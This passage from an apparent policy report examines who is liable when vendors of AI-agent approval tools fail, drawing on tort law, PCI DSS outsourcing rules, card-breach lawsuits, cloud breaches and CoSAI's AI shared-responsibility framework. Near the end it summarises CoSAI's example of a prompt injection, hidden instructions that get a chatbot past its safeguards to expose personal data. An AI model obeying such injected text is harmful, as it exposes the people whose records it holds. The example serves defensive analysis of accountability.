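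The law here is much less settled than regulators' statements about deployers might suggest. CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) said the question of liability for harm to consumers "remains wide open". In December, Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) still found essential gaps, especially for the companies that develop the models. An injured person could try to hold an oversight vendor liable in at least three ways.

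#### Negligence in protecting other people

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* is an influential summary of American case law from the American Law Institute, and many state courts follow its section 324A. It applies when a firm provides a service to a customer and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect someone else. If the firm is careless and that person suffers physical harm, it can be liable in any of three situations:

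- its carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- it had taken over a duty that its customer owed to the injured person;
- the customer or the injured person relied on the service.

Courts have used this rule against firms that inspect workplaces for safety hazards, and an oversight vendor does similar work. The driver would have a reasonable case. A vendor that approves restarts of warehouse machinery should know that people can get hurt. If the retailer had stopped posting a supervisor beside the belt because it trusted the vendor's software, the driver could show reliance. Increased risk would be harder to show, because the vendor could argue that the agent would have restarted the belt even without the software.

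What the vendor agreed to do also matters. With some of HumanLayer's connection methods, the customer's own code had to wait for the reviewer's answer and act on it. A vendor that promised only to deliver a question and return the reply could say that it never agreed to stop the agent.

The biggest obstacle to using Section 324A is its requirement of physical harm. The supplier has lost only money, as would a rejected job applicant. American courts are generally reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes a stranger only financial loss, because a single mistake can cost a huge number of people money. The exceptions are narrow and vary by state. Section 324A is therefore of little use against a vendor that only approves payments.

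#### The vendor as the deployer's legal agent

In law, an "agent" is a person or firm that acts on behalf of another, called the principal. This meaning is separate from the term "AI agent", but it now matters to AI vendors because of *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit about hiring software.

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability, after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with companies that used its screening tools. Workday replied that it wasn't the employer. But the relevant American laws define an employer to include its agents, and in July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Mobley to pursue Workday as an agent of those companies. According to the complaint, employers had delegated part of their traditional role to Workday, because its software recommended some applicants and rejected others. The judge contrasted this with software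 that only applies criteria the employer has set.

In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over could ask to join. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

By the judge's reasoning, an oversight vendor takes on more legal risk as it sells more judgement. Software that compares a payment with a $10,000 threshold applies the customer's rule, while reviewers or a guardian agent deciding which job applicants to reject are much closer to what Mobley alleged about Workday. The added risk could push vendors towards simple routing tools, or towards contracts in which the customer formally makes every decision, even if in practice the customer just clicks "accept".

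The argument's main weakness is that it depends heavily on the wording of discrimination statutes. The driver and the supplier have no similar statute to rely on. Under ordinary agency law, an agent is liable for its own wrongs, so they would still have to prove that the vendor owed them a duty and breached it. Calling the vendor an agent would mostly help them against the retailer, since a principal is often liable for what its agents do. Vendors can also object that legal agents normally work under the principal's control, which hardly describes a firm selling identical software to thousands of customers.

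#### Strict liability for software in the EU

Strict liability means an injured person doesn't have to prove anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies it to defective software, including software that customers use over the internet. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. However, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume some of these points when the technology makes them too hard to prove.

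The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* give 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

If the warehouse were in the EU, the driver could sue the vendor as the maker of a defective product. Others may be liable too if the oversight tool is a "component" of a larger product. A component can be software or certain digital services, but the maker of the larger product must have built it in or agreed to its connection. The answer therefore depends on how the tool reached the agent:

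- If approval tools come with the agent platform, as Cloudflare's do, they are components of that platform. Its maker can be liable for a defect in them.
- If the retailer built its own agent and added the vendor's tool, the retailer may itself count as a manufacturer, because the directive includes firms that make products for their own use. The tool is then a component of the retailer's product.
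- If the retailer bought an agent and connected the vendor's tool without the platform's involvement, the tool is probably not a component of the platform. A platform's maker doesn't agree to every connection that its software technically allows.

In the last case, the vendor can still be liable. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, the maker of a defective component that someone else connected bears the liability if the component is itself a product, and software counts as one. The cases differ in whether anyone else must also pay.

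When several firms are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them. If a court awards the driver €100,000 because both the platform and the vendor's tool were defective, the driver can demand all of it from the platform's maker, which then has to recover the vendor's share. If the vendor has gone out of business, the platform's maker bears that loss.

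Small vendors can get some protection from this. According to the chart, a contract may limit what a manufacturer can recover from a micro or small company that supplied a software component. A start-up with three employees could therefore get a large platform to agree not to pass claims on to it, but the driver could still sue the start-up directly.

A defect would be hard to prove in a tool that let 112 payments through because nobody had set a daily limit, since the tool did what its customer configured it to do. It would be much easier to prove in a machinery-control tool that treats silence as approval by default, since people near the machine could reasonably expect the opposite. A careless decision by the vendor's reviewers wouldn't count as a defect, because their work is a service and not a product.

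The most serious objection is that the directive covers so few kinds of loss. It compensates individuals for injury, for damage to property not used exclusively for work, and for the destruction of data they don't use for work. The driver could claim for the broken arm, but the supplier couldn't claim its $1 million because that is a company's financial loss. Discrimination and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves, which rules out the rejected job applicant and the contractors whose records hackers took from Mercor.

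## How do payment card rules divide duties between merchants and their service providers?

A supplier that has lost only money has few legal ways to recover it from an oversight vendor, so much depends on the contracts between firms. The payment card industry's security rules rest almost entirely on such contracts. They apply to shops that pay other firms to process payments, run firewalls or keep logs, which is similar to the retailer buying oversight.

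The main rulebook is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It covers any organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data, or could affect its security. Its twelve main requirements range from securing networks to monitoring access. The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which payment companies created, writes the standard. The council also qualifies professionals and validates secure products, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Banks and card brands, such as Visa and Mastercard, are responsible for enforcing the standard.

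The brands enforce the standard through a chain of contracts, which Judge Duncan (2023) describes in *Paymentech, L.L.C. v. Landry's Incorporated*. A brand has contracts with issuers, the banks that give cards to consumers, and with acquirers, the banks that process card payments for merchants. The brand has no contract with the merchant, but the acquirer has one that requires the merchant to follow the brand's rules, including PCI DSS.

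The retailer's invoice agent pays suppliers by bank transfer, so PCI DSS doesn't apply to it. Suppose the retailer has a second agent that issues refunds to customers' cards, and the same vendor routes any refund above $500 to a manager. If the approval requests contain card numbers, or if an intruder could use the vendor's software to reach card numbers, the vendor is a "third-party service provider" and the rules on outsourcing apply.

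### What each side must do

Requirement 12.8 sets out the merchant's duties. As worded in PCI SSC's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire D for Service Providers and Attestation of Compliance* (2025), it has five parts:

- **12.8.1:** keep a list of every provider that receives card data or could affect its security, and describe what each one does.
- **12.8.2:** have a written agreement with each provider, in which the provider acknowledges that it is responsible for the security of the card data it handles, or of any it could affect.
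- **12.8.3:** follow an established process for hiring providers, with proper checks beforehand.
- **12.8.4:** check each provider's PCI DSS compliance at least once every 12 months.
- **12.8.5:** record which requirements the provider manages, which the merchant manages and which they share.

Requirement 12.9 gives the provider matching duties. It must supply the written acknowledgement (12.9.1) and, when customers ask, tell them whether it complies and which requirements each party is responsible for (12.9.2). These duties help small merchants most. A retailer that pays a large vendor $60,000 a year can't easily make it fill in a form, but the vendor has to answer if its own compliance depends on doing so.

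A note to PCI DSS requirement 12.8.1 says that hiring a compliant provider doesn't make the merchant compliant or remove its responsibility for its own compliance. The merchant can outsource the work but is still accountable to its acquirer.

### What happens when the provider has no evidence

Requirement 12.8 only obliges a merchant to monitor its providers' compliance, not to use compliant providers, according to PCI SSC's FAQ *How is an entity's PCI DSS compliance impacted*. A merchant could therefore still meet 12.8 if it recorded every year that its provider had never passed an assessment.

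Under a second, more important rule, if a provider carries out a PCI DSS requirement on the merchant's behalf and can't show evidence of meeting it, that requirement counts as "not in place" for the merchant. PCI SSC gives the example of a firm that manages a merchant's network security. Without evidence from that firm, the merchant fails the network requirements in its own assessment.

Suppose the vendor keeps the access logs for the retailer's refund agent. Requirement 10 of PCI DSS covers logging. If the vendor won't show how it protects those logs, the retailer can't count that part of the requirement as in place, even if the logs are flawless. The retailer can press the vendor for evidence, find another vendor or keep the logs itself, but it remains responsible to its acquirer for the logging.

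A third-party service provider (TPSP) with an Attestation of Compliance must give it to customers on request, and the attestation must cover the services they buy, according to PCI SSC's *What evidence is a TPSP expected to provide to customers*. A vendor whose assessor examined only its payment gateway can't use that attestation for its approval software. Some assessments are deliberately partial, such as when a storage company confirms only its physical security and marks everything else as not tested.

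A provider with no assessment of its own can instead give the customer specific evidence for each relevant requirement. This matters for a three-person start-up that may not be able to afford a full assessment. But the customer or its assessor then has to examine the evidence, and many retailers have nobody who can judge whether a vendor's access controls are adequate.

The rule's great advantage is that it applies before anything goes wrong, so nobody has to prove that the vendor was careless or that a customer lost money. Its main weakness is that the merchant may check only once a year. The vendor could show in January that it refuses expired requests, then change the default in February.

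### Why an attestation is not an acknowledgement

To satisfy requirement 12.8.2, a merchant needs the provider's acknowledgement in their written agreement. PCI SSC explains in its notes to the requirement that an attestation, a statement on the provider's website or a responsibility matrix outside the agreement is evidence of compliance and does not replace the acknowledgement.

An attestation describes the provider's controls at the time of an assessment, and the provider can send the same copy to many customers. In the acknowledgement, by contrast, the provider accepts responsibility towards one customer. WithPCI's *12.9.1 Additional requirement for service providers only*, an unofficial copy of the standard, states that the acknowledgement is meant to show the provider's commitment to protecting the data it obtains from customers.

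If hackers later steal the data, the acknowledgement would be much more useful to the retailer than an attestation. The retailer could argue that the vendor broke a promise in their contract, whereas an attestation may have been accurate when it was signed. But Requirement 12.8.2 doesn't set how much the vendor must pay for breaking that promise, so a vendor can accept responsibility in the contract and still limit its liability to a few thousand dollars.

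### A responsibility matrix for the retailer's agent

PCI SSC suggests a responsibility matrix as one way to record who does what. PCI DSS has no requirements for paying invoices, but the method works for any list of controls. For the retailer's invoice agent, a short version could look like this:

| Control | Who carries it out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Set the $10,000 threshold and a daily limit for each account | Retailer | Current rules, with the date of the last change |
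| Refuse a payment if nobody answers | Both: the vendor's software refuses it, and the retailer keeps that setting switched on | A test payment left to expire |
| Cancel credentials that bypass the vendor | Retailer | A list of every credential that can move money |
| Keep a log of approvals | Both: the vendor records them, and the retailer compares them with its bank statement | The log and the results of each comparison |
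| Protect the software that releases payments | Vendor | An assessor's report or test results for this service |

The entries marked "both" need the most care. If the second row were marked only "both", the vendor could assume the retailer had chosen the timeout setting, while the retailer assumed the vendor's default was safe. Splitting the row into two tasks avoids this and takes one more sentence.

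The retailer can use the evidence column to apply the card industry's rule to its own agent. If the vendor can't produce evidence for the last row, the retailer marks that control "not in place" and decides whether the agent should still be able to send large payments.

This matrix would not have helped with the manager who approved 200 requests a day, because it has no row for checking whether approvers read what they approve. The retailer has to think of the rows itself, whereas PCI DSS merchants start from a list that an industry body has written and revised since 2006.

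### Who pays after a breach

Money moves down the same chain of contracts. Landry's, an American company that runs restaurants, hotels and casinos, had malware in its payment systems from May 2014 to December 2015. Investigators found that hackers had exposed about 180,000 Visa and Mastercard cards. They also found that the hackers were able to spread because remote users could enter the company's network without a second proof of identity and staff shared an administrator password that nobody updated regularly.

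The issuers had to refund fraudulent charges and replace cards. To compensate them, the brands imposed charges called "assessments". Visa charged Landry's acquirer, JPMorgan Chase, about $12.5 million. Mastercard charged it about $10.5 million, then cut that by roughly $3 million on appeal. The final total of $20 million comes to about $111 a card.

Chase demanded the money from Landry's, whose contract required it to reimburse such charges immediately. Landry's wanted a court to decide first whether it had broken the security rules. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2023 that Landry's had agreed to let Visa and Mastercard decide that. Landry's couldn't recover the money from them either, because it had no contract with them and the court held that it was paying its own debt.

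A company can owe $20 million without a court ever examining whether it broke the rules, which seems harsh. The arrangement is easier to defend because, as Duncan notes, the card brands must pass on whatever they collect to the issuers, apart from a management fee. It is also quick compared with commercial lawsuits, at least when the merchant doesn't fight it for years.

The acquirer can't always pass the whole loss on to the merchant. After hackers attacked the grocery chain Schnuck Markets in 2013, its card processor, First Data, and its acquirer withheld money from the chain's card sales to cover the card brands' charges. The contract capped Schnuck's liability at $500,000 but made an exception for "fees, fines or penalties" from the brands. First Data and the acquirer argued that this exception covered the issuers' losses.

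Judge Wollman (2017), in *Schnuck Markets, Inc. v. First Data Merchant Services Corp*, disagreed. The cap applied because the charges compensated banks for their losses, so they were neither fees for a service nor fines meant to punish. First Data and the acquirer objected that this made them Schnuck's insurers, but the Eighth Circuit replied that they had chosen to vouch for Schnuck's security. Under the same cap, Landry's would have paid $500,000 of its $20 million.

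A third retailer, Spec's, avoided the charges altogether. Orrick (2019) reports that the Sixth Circuit classed them as consequential damages, meaning losses that don't necessarily follow from a breach of contract, which the contract excluded. First Data, again the processor, had itself broken the contract by withholding Spec's money. Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor* reports that the trial court had also limited "third-party fees and charges" to routine processing costs, much as in Schnuck's case.

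None of these cases tested the last step, from merchant to service provider. Suppose an intruder in the oversight vendor's systems steals 9,000 card numbers from the refund agent's approval requests. At the rate in the Landry's case, the brands would charge the acquirer about $1 million, though the actual amount would depend on the fraud and the brands' rules.

The acquirer would seek payment from the retailer. The clause Landry's signed covered charges resulting from its own failure to follow the rules or from "the compromise of any Payment Instrument Information", and did not specify whose systems had to be compromised. Under similar wording, the retailer would probably have to pay even though it had done nothing wrong. It could then claim against the vendor under their contract, which may cap the vendor's liability. If the retailer's liability to the acquirer were capped at $500,000, as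 Schnuck's was, the acquirer would bear the other half.

### What had Target outsourced?

In December 2013 the American retailer Target disclosed a breach in which hackers took 40 million card numbers. The following March, Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank sued Target and Trustwave, a security firm that had assessed Target against PCI DSS. The banks sought more than $5 million, according to American Banker's *Banks Sue Security Vendor Trustwave After Target Data Breach*.

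The banks' complaint, quoted in eWeek's *Banks Drop Lawsuit Against Target, Trustwave*, alleged that "Target outsourced its data security obligations to Trustwave". The banks also claimed that Trustwave had scanned Target's systems that September and found no vulnerabilities. Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave* reports that they alleged Trustwave monitored Target's network for intruders.

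SC Media's *Trustwave responds to Target breach lawsuit, bank drops out* quotes a letter in which Trustwave's chief executive, Robert McCullen, denied the central claim. He wrote that Target had not outsourced its data security to Trustwave, and that Trustwave had neither monitored the network nor processed card data. Trustmark had withdrawn from the suit the day before the letter. American Banker's *Green Bank Withdraws Suit Against Trustwave, Target* reports that Green Bank withdrew on 31 March, a week after the banks filed the suit. Neither bank gave a reason for withdrawing, and no court decided who was right.

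The disagreement matters because a firm that monitors a network operates a control and can fail by missing an alarm, while an assessor examines controls that someone else operates. Two months before the breach, Trustwave had told Target that the retailer met the card industry's standards. If Trustwave was only the assessor, the banks could perhaps have argued that this opinion was careless, but not that Trustwave should have been monitoring the network when the hackers broke in.

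A responsibility matrix would have shown who had agreed to monitor the network. The banks might still not have seen it, because requirement 12.9.2 entitles only a provider's customers to that information. The unpaid supplier would have the same problem with the retailer's oversight vendor. The supplier could sue over a service that the vendor never sold, and learn of the mistake only from the vendor's reply.

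In December 2014, a judge largely refused to dismiss other banks' claims against Target itself and found that it owed them a duty to protect the card data. Proskauer's *Target Data Breach Ruling Finds Duty Owed to Issuer Banks* (2014) explains that the judge relied on an allegation that Target had deliberately turned off a security feature. The judge didn't decide whether the allegation was true.

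### Who can approve what an AI agent does?

In 2025 PCI SSC published principles for using AI in payment systems. The first requires AI systems to meet the PCI standards that already apply, and the rest are guidance. PCI SSC advises against using AI for work that requires someone to formally accept responsibility, such as "management-level authorization or approvals". It also advises companies to log what an AI system does and hold a person responsible for it. Large teams may run the system, but "ultimate responsibility must come down to a single individual".

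PCI SSC still allows AI to supply information for an approval decision and to carry out the decision afterwards. AI may also act alone to contain an attack, such as by cutting off part of a network. Under these principles, a guardian agent could warn the retailer's manager that a $40,000 invoice looks unusual, but approving it would be up to the manager. The agent could probably also stop the payment, since wrongly stopping a payment is safer than wrongly approving one.

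The difficulty is deciding how much a person can approve at once. PCI SSC gives the example of software updates, which a responsible person might approve separately or with a blanket approval, depending on the risk. If a manager can approve a year of payments in advance, human approval means very little. The $10,000 threshold is already a blanket approval for everything below it.

When one person is named as accountable, everybody knows whom to ask. But the retailer's finance director can't inspect the vendor's code or stop the vendor from changing a default. Unless the director can switch the agent off, naming one person may only decide in advance who gets blamed.

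PCI SSC went into more detail in October 2026 with *Security Considerations for AI Systems*, which covers both the use of AI in payment environments and defences against attackers who use it (Malone, 2026, *Just Published*). *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the guidance allows two arrangements. In one, a person approves each task. In the other, the agent works under monitoring, and the company decides in advance what the agent may do, what still needs approval, what triggers a shutdown and how to reverse a mistake. A suitable person remains ultimately responsible in both. Actions that involve unencrypted card data need explicit human approval.

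Two other recommendations fit the retailer's invoice agent, even though it handles no cards. One is to enforce access limits through independent controls, such as network isolation, which would have helped with the forgotten credential that let the agent go straight to the bank. The other is to avoid combining sensitive data, contact with the outside world and unrestricted untrusted input in one AI system. The invoice agent comes close to having all three, because it holds the retailer's bank details, sends payments and reads strangers' invoices. PCI SSC suggests dividing such work between agents with different permissions.

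IT Business Net's *PCI SSC Publishes Additional Guidance on Securing AI in Payment Environments* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't mandatory and that the PCI standards take precedence where the two differ. PCI SSC holds its own assessors to a similar principle. Under its *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments Guidelines* (2025), they may use AI to review documents or draft reports, but the assessor "always remains responsible for all work performed".

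### What carries over to AI agents

The retailer could copy most of Requirement 12.8 into its vendor contract now. The contract needs a written acknowledgement, a responsibility matrix and the right to see evidence at least once a year. The "not in place" rule is most worth copying, provided the contract attaches a consequence to it. For instance, if the vendor can't show that expired requests are refused, the retailer could stop the agent from sending more than $10,000 until the vendor can. A yearly check is probably too slow for software that changes every week, so the retailer should also repeat the test after each major update.

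A company that buys oversight of its AI agents can't put the same pressure on its vendor that the payment card industry puts on processors. A card processor that ignores PCI DSS may have to answer to the card brands and acquirers its business depends on, while an oversight vendor that refuses to fill in a responsibility matrix risks losing one customer and $60,000.

There is also no agreed list of agent oversight controls to fill in. PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) argues that standards become useful once broad aims turn into defined requirements, common tests and evidence. Agent oversight doesn't have such standards yet, as the opposite timeout defaults at Microsoft and HiveMQ show.

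Losses are also harder to standardise. The card brands can estimate the cost of replacing a card and refunding the fraud on it, and they have data on millions of cards. A failed approval might lead to a loss of $9,000 or $1 million, or to a broken arm, so a formula like the brands' would be difficult to write.

EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for the firms involved in a payment to see what a consumer authorised a shopping agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Six banks have asked for an auditable record of that authorisation, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Such records could settle whether a customer ordered a $900 television, but they wouldn't settle whether the retailer or its vendor should have stopped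 a payment to a supplier.

For now, the card brands' rules cover only one of the vendor's two jobs for the retailer. If the vendor's software leaks card numbers from the refund agent, Visa and Mastercard can charge the acquirer under rules that everyone in the chain has accepted. But they have no authority when the same software releases $1 million to the wrong bank account, so the retailer has only the contract it negotiated.

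## What have disputes over cloud security shown about shared responsibility?

Cloud companies rent out computing over the internet, from bare servers to finished applications. They have divided security work with their customers for well over a decade, mostly without an industry rulebook like PCI DSS. Under the "shared-responsibility model", the provider secures the cloud itself and the customer secures what it puts there. If the retailer stores its supplier file with Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS guards the buildings and maintains the machines, while the retailer decides who may open the file.

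Dave Vellante and Krista Case recall in SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) that many early customers wrongly assumed AWS was protecting their data simply because it was in the cloud.

The dividing line depends on the type of service:

- **Infrastructure:** the customer rents servers and looks after almost everything on them, including the operating system and its security updates.
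- **Platform:** the provider also maintains the operating system, and the customer writes and secures its own application.
- **Software:** the provider runs the whole application, and the customer controls its users, data and settings.

A hosted approval tool is software in this sense. The retailer therefore has only a few tasks, but they include naming the approvers and choosing what happens when a request expires. If the retailer ran an open-source gateway on rented servers instead, it would also have to install the security updates.

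The shared responsibility model divides security tasks between the cloud provider and the customer, but it doesn't settle who should pay when both made a mistake, or how safe the provider must make a setting that the customer controls.

### Capital One and the misconfigured firewall

In July 2019, the American bank Capital One announced that a hacker had stolen data about people who had applied for its credit cards from storage the bank rented from AWS. The theft affected about 98 million Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022). The total was 106 million including Canadians, according to CIO Dive.

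The hacker got in through a firewall that Capital One had misconfigured. They used server-side request forgery, which makes a server send requests on an attacker's behalf. Each server rented from AWS could get temporary credentials from a metadata service at an internal address. The hacker couldn't reach that address from outside, but the firewall could, and it passed on the hacker's request. The service returned credentials that allowed the hacker to read the bank's files.

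Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the FTC to investigate Amazon. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office, they argued that Amazon knew or should have known about the weakness, that its competitors had dealt with it years earlier, and that Amazon therefore "shares some responsibility". CIO Dive reports that the senators' letter also pointed out that Google and Microsoft had mandatory protections against such attacks. Amazon called the claim baseless. In a statement quoted by Law Street Media, it said the attacker had exploited a misconfigured Capital One firewall and that the forged request was only one of many later steps.

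Both accounts can be true. A properly configured firewall would have stopped this attack, but a provider with thousands of customers can predict that some will misconfigure theirs. The comparison with Google and Microsoft is the senators' best point, because it suggests that a safer design was practical at the time.

Capital One's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined the bank $80 million in August 2020. The OCC (2020) said the bank hadn't assessed the risks properly before moving important systems to the cloud and was slow to correct the problems. Associated Press' *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020) adds that the bank's own auditors had missed "numerous weaknesses" in how it managed the cloud. The OCC supervises banks, so the fine is poor evidence that Amazon was blameless.

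Customers filed more than 60 lawsuits naming Amazon and Capital One over a data breach. In September 2020, a federal judge allowed claims including negligence and breach of contract to continue at least in part, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2020). The plaintiffs argued that Amazon had taken on a duty to protect their information with reasonable care, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs argue Amazon, Capital One can't escape data breach case* (2021). Amazon asked the judge to reject the claims without a trial.

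The parties settled before the judge ruled on that request, after the two companies had handed over nearly 3 million pages of documents. Capital One agreed to pay about $190 million into a settlement fund, and the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for $63.27 million of it, or 33.3%. The fund came to less than $2 for each person whose data the hacker took, but the lawyers expected people with valid claims for out-of-pocket losses to recover all or nearly all of those losses.

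The case therefore left open whether a cloud provider owes a duty to its customers' customers. In October 2024, a federal court in California moved towards recognising such a duty when it refused to dismiss a negligence claim against Accellion, which sold a file-transfer application (Inside Class Actions, *California federal court finds plaintiffs plausibly alleged that cloud solution company owed consumers duty of care*, 2024). The ruling is preliminary and concerns exposed personal data, so it may not help a supplier that has lost only a payment.

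In November 2019, AWS released a version of the metadata service that blocks most forged requests of this kind. But customers could keep using the old version, and AWS began making the new one the default on newly released server types only in 2024. An oversight vendor could similarly add a "reject" option for expired requests but leave existing customers on "continue" for years.

### Snowflake and the optional second factor

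Companies use Snowflake's cloud service to store and analyse data. From April 2024, a criminal group stole data from Snowflake's customers and demanded money to keep it private. The group made as much as $2 million, possibly more, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Snowflake and Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, notified about 165 customers that they might be affected.

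The attackers logged in with passwords that malware had copied from infected computers outside Snowflake, some as early as November 2020. According to TechTarget, at least 79.7% of the accounts they used had appeared in earlier leaks of credentials. The customers hadn't changed the passwords or required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone).

SecurityWeek reports that Mandiant found no evidence of a breach of Snowflake's own systems and traced every incident it investigated to a customer's credentials. This gives Snowflake a strong defence under the shared-responsibility model, because customers control their users and passwords, and these customers had left stolen passwords in use for up to three and a half years.

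The case against Snowflake is that it let a password alone open databases that could hold millions of people's records, and left users to enrol in multi-factor authentication themselves. If 99% of a company's 400 users enrol, four accounts remain open to anyone with the password, and an attacker needs only one. Snowflake could close that gap for all its customers at once.

In October 2024, a judicial panel sent lawsuits against Snowflake and several of its customers to a single federal court in Montana. Snowflake had given administrators a way to require multi-factor authentication for every user that July, and accounts created since October 2024 have required it by default for human users. Customers still manage their own users, as they did before the thefts, but those who keep the default settings are now much safer.

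The retailer faces the same risk if its managers can approve payments with only a password. A thief who has one manager's password could approve the agent's $1 million payment, and the approval would look normal in the log. Requiring a code from the manager's phone would make this much harder. The agent can't use a phone code for its own login, so the retailer has to protect that login separately, by limiting and replacing the agent's credentials.

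### Exchange Online and the log that cost extra

A mistake by Microsoft led to the 2023 breach of Exchange Online, its cloud email service, and a customer discovered the breach. In May and June that year, a hacking group linked to China broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and more than 500 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The most detailed account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel of officials and private experts.

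The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. They could use it to sign their own digital passes, and Exchange Online lets in anyone whose pass carries the right signature. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021 but stopped replacing keys of this type that year, after the manual process for doing so contributed to a major outage. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open company and government accounts too.

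Customers could do almost nothing to prevent this. The State Department noticed it because its security team had written an alert for unusual mailbox access, named "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert relied on the MailItemsAccessed log, which Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The department contacted Microsoft on 16 June, and Microsoft took another ten days to realise that someone was using a Microsoft key.

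Victims without the premium licence had much more difficulty tracing the intrusion. Microsoft first told the US Commerce Department that the hackers had entered on 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed access on 6 June. Microsoft switched on the better logging for Commerce, but this recorded only activity from then on. British victims didn't have the logs either, so the UK's cyber security agency struggled to check Microsoft's account of earlier activity.

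The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It found that other cloud providers already had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack. Microsoft also lacked the records to establish how the hackers had obtained the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, soon realised that part of it was wrong, but didn't correct it until March 2024. The board rejected Microsoft's claim that the errors were "not material", because customers had relied on the explanation to judge their own risk.

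The board had no power to fine Microsoft. It recommended that cloud providers take accountability for their customers' security outcomes and stop selling basic security logs as an extra. It said customers should by default get a record of all access to their business data, including access by the provider, kept for at least six months at no extra charge.

Microsoft had already made some concessions on 19 July 2023, eight days after it disclosed the intrusion. It promised standard customers detailed email-access logs and more than 30 other types of log that had been premium features, and it doubled the standard retention period to 180 days. Microsoft argued in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that logs don't prevent attacks but can help investigators, and that customers differ in how they want to store and analyse them. Both points are reasonable, but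 neither justifies charging customers extra for evidence that the provider itself has been hacked.

Directions on Microsoft (2023), a firm that follows the company, noted that the change didn't make all logging free for every business. According to Microsoft, premium customers still get a year of logs by default and can extend that to ten years. If a retailer with 180 days of logs discovered in September that someone had tampered with a payment in January, the records would be gone.

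Free logs are also only useful if someone analyses them. The board heard that few organisations analysed MailItemsAccessed in detail, and State's alert drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that Microsoft would automatically switch on the wider logs for all federal agencies using its audit product, whatever their licence. Nearly a year later, CISA published a guide to help organisations use the logs.

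Before signing, the retailer should ask which records come with its $60,000 plan. From a log of approvals alone, it couldn't tell that 40 requests had expired overnight and that the software had released the payments. The retailer also needs a record of when the vendor's staff change a setting or release a payment, since it can't see inside the vendor's systems.

### Five layers for AI

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, has adapted the cloud model to AI. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), approved in May 2026, divides an AI system into five layers:

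- **AI Business & Usage:** the organisation's policies, staff training and legal compliance.
- **AI Information:** the data the system uses, who may see it and how long anyone keeps it.
- **AI Application:** the application itself, its connections to tools and its safety controls.
- **AI Platform:** the services that run the models and agents.
- **AI Model Provider:** the training, testing and documentation of the model.

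Within these layers, CoSAI wants "exactly one accountable party per component". Here "accountable" means responsible for a component and for fixing it, which is narrower than having to answer to regulators and the public.

CoSAI illustrates the framework with a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text so that a model follows them. The attack gets past a customer-service chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI names four accountable parties:

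- the model provider, for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting known weaknesses;
- the platform provider, for keeping customers' systems apart so that the damage can't spread;
- the application developer, for checking inputs and restricting the chatbot's access to data;
- the deploying organisation, for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may use and preparing for incidents.

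This doesn't break CoSAI's rule, because the four parties are responsible for different components. But the rule can't pin an incident on a single party, and who is responsible under it depends on where someone draws the lines between components. The developer restricts access to data while the deployer defines what access is allowed, so if a chatbot has too much access, either could be at fault.

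The framework also departs from its own rule for the most autonomous agents. It sorts agents into levels of autonomy from L0, where the system only provides information, to L5, where it acts fully on its own. At L4 and L5, the agent platform's provider shares accountability with the application developer for what the agent does. The retailer's invoice agent doesn't fit a single level, since only payments above $10,000 need approval. Accountability might therefore differ between an invoice for $9,900 and one for $10,100.

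An outside oversight vendor also has no obvious place among the eight kinds of participant CoSAI lists, which include model providers, application developers and the people who govern an organisation's AI. The closest is the agent platform provider, which has primary responsibility for safety controls when an agent uses tools, but the retailer's vendor runs neither the agent nor its platform.

CoSAI divides human oversight on agent platforms more usefully. The customer writes the rules for overriding the agent and referring decisions to someone more senior, and the provider supplies the mechanism. CoSAI also recommends testing the override every three months for agents at L2 and L3, and testing the off switch at least monthly at L4 and L5. The retailer could include an unanswered request in each test.

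### Testing the rule on an expired request

In failure version B, the $1 million payment went ahead because the approver had left the company and the retailer had kept the vendor's default for unanswered requests. If "approval" is a single component, CoSAI's rule can't work, since both companies had charge of part of it. Dividing it further gives clearer answers:

| Component | Accountable party | What happened |
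|---|---|---|
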